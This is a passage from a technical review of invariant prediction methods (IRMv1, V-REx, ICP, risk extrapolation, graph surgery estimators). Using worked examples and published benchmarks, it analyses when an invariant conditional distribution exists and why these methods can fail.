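For squared loss, the derivative that IRMv1 penalises is 2·E[f² − fY], so the penalty is zero when E[f²] = E[fY] in each environment. In the two-cause example,

E[f²] = a² − 2ab + 3b² + (c + bm)²

E[fY] = a + m(c + bm).

Subtracting the second from the first gives

(a² − 2ab + 3b² − a + c²) + c(2b − 1)·m + (b² − b)·m².

A quadratic in m that is zero at −1, 0 and 1 has all its coefficients equal to zero. The last coefficient is zero only if b = 0 or b = 1, and the middle one is then zero only if c = 0. If b = 1, the first becomes a² − 3a + 3, which has no real root. If b = 0, it becomes a² − a, so a is 0 or 1. Therefore, the only linear predictors with zero penalty are f = 0 and f = C2.

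C2 has the lower risk of the two, so it minimises the IRMv1 objective as λ goes to infinity. It is the observed cause of Y with its correct causal coefficient, but its risk as a predictor is 2 + m². ERM has lower risk for every value of m, including values far outside the training range, so this predictor does worse than ERM however large the shift in C1.

C2 is not an invariant predictor either, because the mean of Y given C2 is C2 + m. Its IRMv1 penalty is still zero, because the penalty only tests whether rescaling the prediction would help, not whether adding a constant would. If the penalty also tested the intercept, it would require b = 1, and then no value of a would work. The penalty would therefore be above zero for every linear predictor, which a user could notice. The actual penalty is always zero at f = 0, so the existence of a zero-penalty solution is no evidence that anything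 is invariant.

With only the environments m = −1 and m = 1, ERM gives (5·C2 + 2·X)/3. Least squares makes E[f² − fY] zero over the pooled data. Because the model has no intercept, this quantity depends on m only through m², which is 1 in both environments, so it is also zero in each of them. The ERM solution therefore has zero penalty, and IRMv1 returns it at every λ, even though its mean residual is −1/3 in one environment and 1/3 in the other.

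### V-REx equalises the risks

V-REx penalises differences in risk, and in the formula for R(m) only the last term, ((1 − b)m − c)², depends on m. It takes the same value at −1, 0 and 1 only if b = 1. The risk is then 2 + (2 − a)² + c², which is smallest at a = 2 and c = 0. So with a heavy enough penalty V-REx returns 2·C2 + X, and

Y − (2·C2 + X) = (noise in Y) − (noise in X).

The risk no longer depends on C1, so it is 2 for every m and, more generally, for any distribution of C1. Anchor regression, a method for shifts of limited size, converges to the same predictor here.

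| Predictor | Returned by | Risk | m = 0 | m = ±1 | m = ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fallback after ICP | 3 + m² | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| C2 | IRMv1, heavy penalty | 2 + m² | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 1.625·C2 + 0.625·X | ERM | 1.53 + 0.14m² | 1.53 | 1.67 | 2.80 |
| 2·C2 + X | V-REx, heavy penalty | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The V-REx predictor does worse than ERM in all three training environments and beats it only when |m| exceeds about 1.8, so the better choice depends on how large a shift one expects.

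The penalty also has to be very large, because the variance of the risks is proportional to (1 − b)⁴, which becomes tiny well before b reaches 1. At β = 100 the weight on X is 0.73, and at β = 10,000 it is still 0.92. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, penalise the standard deviation of the risks instead, which in this example gives a weight of 0.95 at a penalty of 100. They conclude that their method finds a robust predictor, but an invariant one only under certain conditions.

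The predictor 2·C2 + X is robust in this sense but not invariant. Given its value f, the mean of Y is (2f + m)/3, so when f is 3, Y averages 2 in the environment with m = 0 and 2.33 in the one with m = 1. The overall risk is still the same in both. The predictor also isn't causal, because the causal coefficients of C2 and X are 1 and 0. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* has a theorem that links equal risks to causal coefficients, but it doesn't apply here because C1 is unobserved.

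Equal risks in training do not guarantee equal risks in other environments. When the only training environments are m = −1 and m = 1, the ERM solution has risk 1.67 in both, so V-REx leaves it unchanged, as IRMv1 does. The same solution has risk 2.56 at m = 3.

### What exactly stays the same?

The methods disagree because each looks for a different kind of invariance.

| What is the same in every environment | Method | Linear predictors that satisfy it here |
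|---|---|---|
| Distribution of Y given the features | ICP | None |
| Mean of Y given the features | Exact IRM, squared loss | None |
| Distribution of the residual Y − f | ICP's test for hidden variables | a·C2 + X + c, for any a and c |
| Risk | V-REx | a·C2 + X + c, for any a and c |
| Best scaling factor equal to 1 | IRMv1 | 0 and C2 |

An invariant distribution implies an invariant mean, and an invariant residual distribution implies equal risks under squared loss. Risks can be equal without an invariant residual distribution, as with the ERM solution for m = −1 and m = 1, whose residuals have different means.

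An invariant conditional distribution does not guarantee equal risks either. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a target Y equal to −1 or 1 and two covariates that take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the mean of Y is 0.3·X1 given X1 and 0.3·X2 given X2. Since Y has only two values, its conditional distribution given either covariate is also invariant. But X2 is 0 more often in some environments than in others, and when it is 0 it provides no information about Y. Under half the squared error, the predictor 0.3·X1 always has risk 0.47, while 0.3·X2 has risk 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ measures how often X2 is 0 and lies between −1/6 and 1/3. If θ is negative in all training environments, IRM returns 0.3·X2, although its risk can approach 0.50 in other environments.

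*Invariant Probabilistic Prediction* (Henzi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studies interventions that replace the covariates with any function of their original values but leave the mechanism of Y fixed. Hidden confounding may link the noise in Y to the covariates. If the noise is additive and the prediction is the mean that Y would have under do(X = x), the error is the noise in Y, which the intervention doesn't change. This prediction therefore has the same squared-error risk under every intervention on the covariates, and no other point prediction has a lower worst-case risk.

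The same does not hold for probabilistic predictions, which give a whole distribution for Y. Henzi and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently general class of models, no loss function gives the interventional distribution of Y the same risk under all interventions. For example, the noise in Y may be larger at some covariate values than at others. A correct normal forecast with standard deviation σ has an expected logarithmic loss of log σ plus a constant. If an intervention moves all cases to a region where σ is twice as large, this loss rises by log 2, or about 0.69, although every forecast is correct. Invariance is possible if the interventions are restricted and the loss is suitably chosen. Henzi and colleagues propose an estimator that includes V-REx as a special case.

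Their theory does not cover interventions on latent variables, such as the one on C1 in the two-cause example, but their simulations suggest that the method can be robust to those too. In the example, a normal forecast with mean 2·C2 + X and variance 2 does have the same expected logarithmic loss in every environment, because the forecast error is normal with mean 0 and variance 2 in all of them. Its 90% prediction intervals contain Y 90% of the time in each hospital, but not for each kind of patient.

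### Failures when there is something to find

The best-known criticisms of IRM concern a different situation, in which an invariant relation exists but the method misses it. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses data with invariant features, which have a fixed joint distribution with the label, and d environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. It assumes that each method has infinite data and that P(Y) is constant. The first version of the paper explains that P(Y) must be constant because the best intercept of a logistic regression includes the log-odds of the label, so no classifier would be invariant if P(Y) varied. The changing mean of Y causes the same problem in the two-cause example.

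If the covariates are a linear function of these features and there are more than d training environments, linear IRM recovers the best invariant predictor under mild conditions. With d or fewer environments and linearly independent environmental means, some representation that uses environmental features also satisfies the IRM constraint. It has a lower training risk, so IRM selects it over the invariant predictor.

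The proof constructs such a representation. The best coefficient for separating two normally distributed classes with means μ and −μ and the same variance is 2μ divided by the variance. Rosenfeld and colleagues look for a weighted sum of the environmental features that makes this ratio the same in every training environment. Each environment adds one equation, and each of the d environmental features has a weight to choose, so a solution exists as long as there are no more than d environments. Ruling out such a solution in a problem with 1,000 environmental features would therefore take at least 1,001 environments, which few datasets have.

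With non-linear representations, even many environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that outputs only the invariant features for inputs near the training data and all features for inputs elsewhere. Its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially as d grows, because it outputs all features for almost no training inputs. But in a test environment sufficiently far from the training ones, it makes the same predictions as ERM on nearly every input. If the environmental correlations reverse strongly enough there, almost all of its predictions are wrong. Similar results hold for V-REx. These results show that a bad solution can look nearly optimal, but not how often training finds one.

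Kamath and colleagues criticise IRMv1 more directly, using an abstract version of Colored MNIST. The label Y is −1 or 1. X1, which stands for the digit, disagrees with Y 10% of the time in every environment. X2, which stands for the colour, disagrees with Y 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The best invariant predictor is 0.8·X1. The table gives half the squared error of three predictors in a test environment where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time.

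| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 as λ goes to infinity | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does. Besides 0 and the invariant predictor, the scaling condition has two solutions that use colour, and one of these has the lowest training risk. Adding environments doesn't help if colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in all of them. The same weakness let C2 pass in the two-cause example, but here the invariant predictor was available.

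In experiments with neural networks on this version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, so the failure was less severe than in theory.

Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, show that V-REx can fail to find the invariant predictor even with infinite data, for the reason the example with θ illustrates. This can happen when the distribution of the invariant features changes between environments, for example because one hospital has more smokers, and some cases are harder to predict than others. They propose reweighting the cases so that the invariant features have matching distributions before comparing risks, and prove that this removes spurious features in a linear model with more environments than spurious features. The proof assumes that the distribution of Y given the invariant features is fixed. The two-cause example has no such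 features, so the remedy does not apply there.

Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, study an objective that pushes the representations of different classes into separate subspaces. They add a requirement, modelled on IRM, that the same coding operator be optimal in all training environments. In their example, one feature always equals the label and another usually does. A representation that uses only the second feature satisfies the requirement, but its classifier can misclassify almost every test case if that feature's correlation with the label reverses.

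### Failures of optimisation and sample size

A useless result may also come from the optimiser. On one version of Colored MNIST, *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports a test risk of 0.69 for IRMv1 trained with the usual penalty method, the same as a classifier that gives both classes a probability of 50%. A better predictor existed, since an oracle reached 0.24, and training with the same IRMv1 objective but a different optimisation method reached 0.47.

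Optimisation can also keep IRMv1 from reaching its own solution in the two-cause example. For a predictor with weight b on X, the penalty summed over the three environments is at least (8/3)·b²(1 − b)². At b = 0.5, this bound is 0.167. The ERM solution has b = 0.625 and a penalty of 0.146. If training starts there and takes gradient steps small enough never to increase the objective, the penalty cannot rise above 0.146, because no predictor has a lower total risk than ERM. Training therefore never crosses b = 0.5 and never reaches C2, whatever the value of λ. With a heavy penalty, it stops near 1.25·C2 + 0.75·X, where the risk is about 1.88 + 0.06m². The failed optimisation therefore gives the user a predictor with lower risk than C2 in every environment.

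Sampling error can make an invariant relation disappear from the data. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments in which X1 disagrees with Y exactly 25% of the time. They change these rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and the rates for X2 by similar amounts, as random sampling might. IRM with the exact scaling condition finds the invariant predictor in the original environments but returns f = 0 in the altered ones. They think exact constraints are extremely likely to leave no invariant predictor in finite data. IRMv1 with a fixed λ tolerates small violations, and ICP's tests allow for sampling error. An ICP rejection is therefore better evidence of a real difference between environments than a trivial solution from exact IRM is.

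### Is an empty result a useful warning?

Defenders of ICP can reply that returning nothing is the right response when nothing is invariant. Peters and colleagues count it as an advantage that ICP makes no causal claim when the data do not support one. They also argue that if the environment affects Y directly, this usually reduces the method's power without leading to false conclusions. The two-cause example supports them when data are plentiful, because ICP rejects every subset and returns no false cause. But the example also shows the limits of their argument, because ICP can return X with small samples or with the weaker test for hidden variables.

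The warning also doesn't show what went wrong. ICP may reject every subset because a cause is missing, because the mechanism of Y changes, because the true relation isn't linear, or merely because Y is noisier in some environments than in others.

A graded measure could help here. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025) estimates a coefficient for each environment and a shared one, then calculates the proportion of the posterior variability in their differences that comes from differences between environments. If the true coefficients differ, this proportion approaches 1 as the data grow. The measure would miss the change in the two-cause example if it covered only the slopes, because the regression of Y on C2 and X has slopes 1.5 and 0.5 in every environment and only the intercept, m/2, changes.

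IRMv1 and V-REx are harder to defend because they always return a predictor. In the two-cause example, both can reduce their penalties to zero, so a user who looks only at the penalty would not notice a problem. A better check is to refit the top layer, including its intercept, separately in each environment. For C2, the refitted intercepts are −1, 0 and 1. For 2·C2 + X, they are −1/3, 0 and 1/3, and the slope is 2/3 instead of 1.

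## How can one tell whether an invariant conditional exists, and how often does one?

We can prove algebraically that the two-cause example has no invariant conditional because its equations are given. Real data come without equations, so researchers instead test for invariance, measure how much P(Y given X) changes, or reason from what they know about the environments.

### Testing every subset

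ICP and the subset search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues both go through all 2^d subsets S of the d covariates and test whether Y is independent of the environment E given S.

If every test rejects, that is good evidence that no subset is invariant. Suppose some subset is invariant, and each test rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time. The tests can all reject only if the test of that subset rejects, so they all reject at most 5% of the time, however many subsets there are. The largest of the 2^d p-values is therefore a valid p-value for the hypothesis that some subset is invariant.

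An acceptance is weaker evidence, because even when no subset is invariant, each test has some chance of missing the difference between environments, and a single miss makes it look as if an invariant subset exists. Four covariates give 16 subsets to test, and 20 give more than a million.

Numbers like that also make the search impractical for data with many covariates. Zuo and Wang left ICP out of a comparison on US census records because they could not search all the subsets of the 590 covariate columns. Even a complete search would miss an invariant combination of columns, such as the earlier average (X1 + X2)/2, because it covers only subsets.

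### How the tests can mislead

A test may accept a subset only because there are too few data to reject it. In the two-cause example, the regression of Y on C2 and X leaves mean residuals of −0.375, 0 and 0.375 in the three environments, with a variance of 1.53. A standard power calculation for comparing three means at the 5% level shows that detecting this difference 90% of the time requires about 70 cases per environment. If m were −0.25, 0 and 0.25 instead, it would require about 630. A study with 200 cases per environment would then accept {C2, X} more often than not.

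The opposite error occurs when the regression has the wrong form. Suppose Y = X² + noise in every environment, so that {X} is invariant. X has mean 0 everywhere, but its variance is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. A linear regression on the pooled data gives a flat line at 2.5. The residuals average −1.5 in the first environment and 1.5 in the second, so the linear version of ICP rejects {X}. A more flexible regression avoids this error but needs more data to detect real differences. The 5% limit on the chance of wrongly rejecting every set also depends on the regression having the right form.

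Finally, a correct acceptance applies only to the environments in the data. Suppose the training environments of the two-cause example differ only in how noisy X is, and m is 0 in all of them. Then {C2} is invariant, and ICP will usually accept it. If m is 3 in the next environment, predictions from C2 are too low by 3 on average. More data from the same training environments would not have revealed the problem.

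Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, observed a related failure in neural networks. They trained classifiers to identify the environment from a network's features. On Colored MNIST, most of the algorithms they studied produced features with similar distributions across the training environments, but not across unseen ones. This result concerns the distribution of the features, P(Φ(X)), rather than P(Y given Φ(X)), but in both cases invariance across the training environments does not guarantee invariance across unseen ones.

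With labelled data from the new environments, one can check more directly. Galstyan and colleagues fit one classifier to the features from old and new environments together, then compare its error in the new environments with that of a classifier fitted to the new environments alone. A large gap means that no single classifier of that kind works well everywhere with these features. A small gap does not establish invariance, because the comparison counts only wrong labels. If the probability of pneumonia given some features is 0.6 in one environment and 0.9 in another, the conditional distribution differs, but the best guess is pneumonia in both.

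### Measuring how much changes

A test gives a verdict but not the size of the change. Mutual information provides a measure of size. I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing B reduces the expected log loss of the best prediction of A, and it is zero exactly when A and B are independent. Its chain rule splits the total difference between environments into two parts:

I(X, Y; E) = I(X; E) + I(Y; E given X).

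*An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) calls the first part covariate shift and the second concept shift. It applies the rule to two environments, training and test, but the rule holds for any number.

To estimate the second part, one can train one model to predict Y from X and another to predict Y from X and the environment label, then compare their log losses on held-out data. If the first model is too rigid, the environment label may lower the loss only because it compensates for that model's errors, as in the example with X².

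For the two-cause example, numerical integration gives a total shift of 0.18 (using natural logarithms), of which 0.14 is covariate shift and 0.04 is concept shift. The concept shift is small because C2 and X together already give a fair estimate of C1, so adding the environment label reduces the squared error only from 1.625 to 1.5.

If I(Y; E given X) is positive, P(Y given X) differs between environments, so conditioning on the full covariate set does not give an invariant conditional. Conditioning on a smaller set or another representation still might, because discarding part of X, such as an unstable effect of Y, can remove the difference.

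Discarding information can also increase concept shift, as Federici and colleagues point out. In the two-cause example, the concept shift is 0.04 given both covariates, 0.08 given X alone, 0.14 given C2 alone and 0.10 given neither. Dropping X from the full set, which leaves only C2, more than triples the shift even though X does not cause Y.

The chain rule can sometimes rule out every representation at once. For any function Φ,

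I(Y; E) ≤ I(Φ(X), Y; E) = I(Φ(X); E) + I(Y; E given Φ(X)).

Since Φ(X) cannot carry more information about the environment than X does, it follows that

I(Y; E given Φ(X)) ≥ I(Y; E) − I(X; E).

So if the distribution of the target differs more between environments than that of the covariates, no representation is invariant. The two hospitals with identical patients and different rates of diagnosis are the extreme case, where I(X; E) is zero. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-cause example, I(Y; E) is 0.10 and I(X; E) is 0.14, so the condition is not met, but no representation is invariant there either. The condition is also unlikely to hold when the environment is easy to predict from the covariates, as the hospital often is from clinical variables.

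Concept shift also limits how well any single model can perform. Federici and colleagues measure a model's error by its excess log loss over the true P(Y given X) in each environment. They prove that if training and test cases are equally common, the training and test errors sum to at least twice the concept shift. A model that uses all of X and fits the training distribution perfectly must therefore have a positive test error whenever P(Y given X) changes.

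### Three verdicts on one dataset

Three analyses of the UCI bicycle data reached different conclusions about whether any subset of four weather covariates is invariant. The data contain 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. The usual task is to predict the square root of the number of rentals from temperature, "feeling" temperature, humidity and wind speed.

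In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, Subbaswamy and colleagues treated the four seasons as environments and ran the search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, which selected humidity and wind speed. They then trained random forests on one season at a time and tested them on the other three. Forests that used only these two covariates had an average squared error of 58 in the new seasons, compared with 51 for forests that used all four, but their errors varied less, with a range of 35 instead of 105.

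These results suggest the pair is more stable than the full set, but they do not establish that it is invariant. The search used data from all four seasons, so no unseen season was left for testing invariance.

In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy and colleagues assumed a causal graph in which unobserved factors related to time affect both the weather variables and rentals, and the mechanisms of temperature, humidity and wind speed differ between seasons. If this graph is right, no subset is invariant. They did not test the graph directly, but they ran the same subset search within each year, training on three seasons and predicting the fourth. When the search found no usable subset, they predicted the training mean.

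| Season predicted | Least squares, 2011 | Subset search, 2011 | Least squares, 2012 | Subset search, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 | 32.6 |
| 2 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 39.3 | 46.1 |
| 3 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 47.7 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 46.2 | 46.1 |

The search had a much larger squared error in three of the eight cases and about the same error in the other five. Subbaswamy and colleagues think this lends some credibility to their graph. The support is weak because an invariant subset can also predict poorly when it leaves out useful covariates. In the first season of 2011, the standard error over repeated subsamples was 2.04, compared with at most 0.22 in the other seven cases. The search may have chosen different subsets of covariates in different subsamples for that season.

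In the third analysis, Zuo and Wang treated each of 730 days as an environment. They divided the days into five consecutive blocks, held out each block in turn and ran ICP on the rest. ICP accepted no subset in any of the five folds. Its fallback, which predicts the same value for every hour, had a mean squared error of 47.44, compared with 35.08 for least squares on all four covariates. Because ICP found no invariant subset, this gap measures the error added by ignoring the weather, not the error added by using an invariant subset.

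These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different sets of environments. If the distribution of rentals given humidity and wind speed were the same every day, it would also be the same every season, since a season is a collection of days. But the distribution can be the same across seasons while differing between days. For example, rain is not among the four covariates, so a rainy day can have far fewer rentals than expected from those covariates. If such days are equally common in all seasons at any given humidity and wind speed, they can affect each season's distribution equally.

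A single day can easily lead ICP to reject a subset. Zuo and Wang compared each day's residuals with those of all other days, using a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level among the comparisons. Each fold had 584 training days with about 24 records each. As a rough calculation, if the records are independent, one day causes rejection when its mean residual is about 0.8 standard deviations from the rest. For least squares on all four covariates, that is about 5 units on the square-root scale, equivalent to a drop from 144 rentals an hour to about 50.

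The day-level rejection has the clearest statistical guarantee of the three verdicts, but the guarantee holds only if the relation is linear and the hours are independent. Rentals may rise with temperature and then fall in extreme heat, and hours on the same day probably share influences that the data do not record. The graph-based verdict instead concerns what stays the same if seasons may change the weather mechanisms in any way, which the two observed years cannot settle. For predicting next winter's rentals, the most relevant check would be to search for an invariant subset in some seasons and test it in a season not used in the search.

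### What accuracy comparisons can show

Most of the wider evidence comes from benchmarks that compare accuracy in new environments. Accuracy alone cannot show whether an invariant set exists, because ERM can be more accurate than a causal predictor in either case. In the two-cause example, where nothing is invariant, ERM beats a predictor based on the observed cause C2. It also beats an invariant causal predictor when the covariates include an effect of Y that remains reliable.

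*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) makes the most direct comparison of causal and unrestricted predictors, using 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen of these tasks come from TableShift, which *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner and colleagues, 2023) introduced. TableShift contains 15 binary classification tasks, each paired with a distribution shift.

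For each task, Nastl and Hardt used existing research to select a set of covariates that almost certainly cause the target and a larger set that arguably do. To predict diabetes, for example, the first set included education and former smoking, and the second added obesity, which may both cause diabetes and result from it or its treatment. They left high blood pressure out of both sets because it is likely an effect of diabetes. They then trained many kinds of model on each set, tuned them on data from the training environments and tested them in a new environment.

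In all 16 tasks, models using all covariates were more accurate than models using only the causal sets, both in the training environments and in the new one. Their accuracy also did not fall more in the new environment than that of the causal models. Adding effects of the target to the causal covariates improved accuracy in new environments. IRM and V-REx, which could be run only on the eight tasks with enough training environments, usually performed within the range of standard models restricted to the causal or arguably causal covariates.

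Some of this gap reflects how much information the causal sets leave out; for hospital mortality, the stricter set had 5 of 7,491 covariates. Nastl and Hardt also say that their findings do not contradict the theory, whose assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data. Their experiments are good evidence that restricting a model to known causes is a poor default for tasks like these, but much weaker evidence about whether an invariant conditional exists. The conditional given a hand-picked set of causes may vary across environments even if the conditional given another subset of covariates does not. The similar drops in accuracy do not show whether one exists either, since even an invariant predictor becomes less accurate if the new environment has more hard cases.

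Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps, using Nastl and Hardt's measurements of concept shift for individual covariates. Many of the largest shifts occurred in covariates labelled as causal, such as place of birth and race when predicting income. Many non-causal covariates had little or no concept shift, which helps explain why models that used them did well.

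Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels are wrong or unobserved variables confound the relation. But a cause can also show a large concept shift when it belongs to an invariant set. In the two-cause example, if both causes are observed, {C1, C2} is invariant, but the mean of Y given C2 alone still changes with m. Testing this explanation would require measuring the shift for sets of covariates, not one covariate at a time.

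They also ran a simulation with Y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise, where x is the causal covariate and r is a vector of other covariates. The factor s was 1 in training and either 1 or −1 in the test. The model with all covariates did better when s stayed at 1, and the model with only x did better when s became −1. If the covariates in r are independent of x and of each other, with mean 0 and variance 1, and B is the sum of the squared entries of b, then the error of the model with only x is 1 + B in both cases, while the error of the full model rises from 1 to 1 + 4B when s changes to −1.

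If this equation were read literally as a causal mechanism, r would also be a cause of Y, and the change in s would be a change in the mechanism of Y. The simulation is more useful for illustrating how much a correlation must change before leaving it out helps.

### How common are changes in P(Y given X)?

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) bears more directly on whether an invariant conditional exists. It examines natural shifts in five tabular datasets, using 86,000 model configurations, and finds that changes in P(Y given X) were the main kind of shift in 80% of the 169 pairs of training and target populations.

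This shows that the distribution of Y given all the covariates is often not invariant in such data. Like a positive I(Y; E given X), it doesn't rule out an invariant conditional based on a subset of the covariates or another representation. Liu and colleagues also point out that existing benchmarks implicitly focus on covariate shift, and that earlier findings about which algorithms perform well can fail to hold when P(Y given X) changes.

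In a related objection, summarised by Zuo and Wang, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue that many benchmarks favour ERM because their shifts do not disrupt the spurious correlations that ERM exploits. For instance, a model that relies on scanner traces loses no accuracy on a benchmark whose hospitals all have the same policy on portable scanners. On this view, ERM's good results show that the tested shifts did not harm it, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform under shifts that reverse those correlations. The objection does not show that an invariant predictor exists in these datasets either.

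These studies suggest that useful invariant sets are hard to find in ordinary tabular data, and that the full set of covariates is often not invariant. They do not measure how often no subset is invariant, let alone how often no representation is. Those frequencies would also depend on which environments one counts, as the bicycle data show.

### When ERM comes close to an invariant predictor

ERM may also do well because, under some conditions, it learns nearly the same predictor as an invariance-based method. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that large differences between training environments can cause this. In their main example, ERM predicts Y from a cause of Y and an effect equal to Y plus noise. If the noise in Y has variance b and the noise in the effect has variance c, ERM gives weight c/(b + c) to the prediction from the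 cause and b/(b + c) to the effect. With b = 1, the effect gets half the weight when c = 1 but only a tenth when c = 9.

They also prove that the ERM solution is an invariant predictor if the data contain all the causes of Y and the causal relation is linear, unconfounded and the same everywhere. The result also requires that the covariates include no unstable effects of Y. In their own example, the causal relation is fixed, yet ERM gives some weight to the effect whenever b is positive.

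Their experiments on Colored MNIST fit the general idea. Colour disagreed with the label 10% of the time in one training environment and 90% of the time in the test environment. Raising the rate in the second training environment from 20% to 50% increased ERM's test accuracy from 28.3% to 49.5% and IRM's from 15.2% to 57.4%. A model trained on grey images, which cannot use colour, reached 64.5%.

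But besides making the environments differ, a rate of 50% makes colour useless in the second one, which weakens the average correlation between colour and label. The formula doesn't separate these two effects either, because in pooled data c is the average noise variance over the environments. ERM gives the effect the same small weight whether c is 9 in every environment or varies around an average of 9. In these examples, then, ERM does better because the spurious covariate is less informative on average, and differences between environments are one way to make it so.

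Zheng and Teng used only synthetic data and acknowledge that few real situations satisfy their causal assumption. They assume an invariant mechanism with observed causes, so their results describe when ERM approaches an existing invariant predictor but provide no evidence that one usually exists. In the two-cause example, larger differences between environments also help, but they move ERM towards the V-REx solution, 2·C2 + X, which is not invariant. With m = −10, 0 and 10, ERM returns 1.985·C2 + 0.985·X, which is close to that solution.

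## Can a causal graph supply a stable predictor when no conditional distribution is stable?

In this section, a conditional or interventional distribution is stable if it is the same in every environment. In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy and colleagues predict from an interventional distribution instead of a conditional one, because it can be stable even when no useful conditional distribution is. Their method requires a causal graph and knowledge of which mechanisms may change.

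### Selection diagrams

A selection diagram is a causal graph with extra nodes, called selection nodes, that mark where environments may differ. An arrow from a selection node to a variable means that the variable's mechanism may change in any way between environments. A variable with no such arrow has the same mechanism in every environment. The variable E played the same role in earlier sections.

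The missing arrows are the strong assumptions. In the aspirin example, the diagram has one selection node, with an arrow into aspirin, because only the prescription policy differs between hospitals. The share of smokers, the cancer risk of smokers and non-smokers, and the way pain arises must therefore be the same at every hospital.

### Graph surgery on the aspirin example

Write T for lung cancer (the target), A for aspirin, C for chest pain and K for smoking, which the data do not record. The joint distribution is a product of four mechanisms:

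P(K) · P(T given K) · P(A given K) · P(C given T, A).

Only the third factor changes between hospitals. Conditioning on aspirin or pain makes the prediction depend on it, which is why only the empty set is invariant. Now imagine an intervention that sets each patient's aspirin use to the value it already has. Nobody's aspirin use changes, but the arrows into A disappear from the graph and the third factor disappears from the product. Summing the remaining factors over K gives

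P(T, C given do(A)) = P(T) · P(C given T, A).

Dividing this product by its sum over both values of T gives the predictor P(T given C, do(A)). We can estimate both factors without data on smoking, and neither depends on the prescription policy.

Suppose 10% of patients at a chest clinic have lung cancer. Among aspirin users, 50% of those with cancer have chest pain, compared with 10% of those without. For an aspirin user with pain, the predicted probability of cancer is

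0.1 · 0.5 / (0.1 · 0.5 + 0.9 · 0.1) = 0.05/0.14 ≈ 0.36.

For an aspirin user without pain it is 0.06. The only invariant conditional distribution, P(T), gives both patients 0.10.

The ordinary conditional probability has the same formula, but with P(T given A) in place of P(T). The two formulas give the same result at a hospital that prescribes aspirin without regard to smoking. If 20% of aspirin users at another hospital have cancer, then 56% of its aspirin users with pain have cancer, but the surgery estimator still predicts 36%. A stable prediction is therefore the same at every hospital, but it may not match the frequencies at any of them.

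### The general procedure

For an arbitrary graph, the graph surgery estimator works as follows.

1. Draw the selection diagram.
2. Remove the unobserved variables. A chain of arrows through unobserved variables becomes a single arrow, and an unobserved common cause becomes a two-headed arrow between its effects. If a selection node pointed to an unobserved variable, it now points to the observed variables that this variable affects. Every observed variable with an arrow from a selection node is called mutable.
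3. For each subset Z of the covariates that are not mutable, consider the distribution of the target given Z under an intervention on all mutable variables.
4. Check whether this distribution is identifiable, meaning that the graph and the training distribution determine it uniquely. An existing procedure, the ID algorithm, either returns a formula for it or reports that none exists.
5. Normalise the formula by dividing it by its sum over the values of the target.
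6. Of all the predictors obtained this way, keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out training data.

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound, meaning that any predictor it returns is stable if the diagram is correct. This holds because intervening on every mutable variable deletes every arrow out of the selection nodes, which disconnects them from the rest of the diagram. They also prove that the procedure is complete, meaning that if it fails, no stable predictor of this interventional kind can be estimated from the training distribution using the graph alone.

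They then show that surgery solves strictly more problems than feature selection. Whenever an invariant set exists, the target's conditional distribution given that set equals one of the interventional distributions in step 3, so surgery succeeds too. In the aspirin example, surgery succeeds where feature selection finds nothing better than the empty set.

Surgery can even succeed when the empty set is not invariant. Suppose a drug affects recovery only through its level in the blood, and doctors decide whom to treat partly by how ill the patients are, which the data do not record. If hospitals have different treatment policies, no set of covariates is invariant, but surgery returns

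Σ_m P(recovery given treatment m, blood level) · P(m).

Both factors change with the policy, but the sum does not, because it equals the probability of recovery given blood level and severity, averaged over the fixed distribution of severity.

In this graph, known as the front-door graph, the surgery estimator also has the lowest worst-case squared error of any predictor. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove this for problems where the interventional distribution either equals an ordinary conditional distribution or does not depend on the mutable variables. The aspirin example meets neither condition, because the prediction depends on aspirin use. The general result is only that surgery is optimal among stable distributions, which are compared by their loss in the training environments.

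### When the target's own mechanism is unstable

If the target's mechanism can change arbitrarily, no invariant set exists. Surgery then also intervenes on the target, which deletes every arrow into it. The target's causes no longer help to predict it, but its effects still can.

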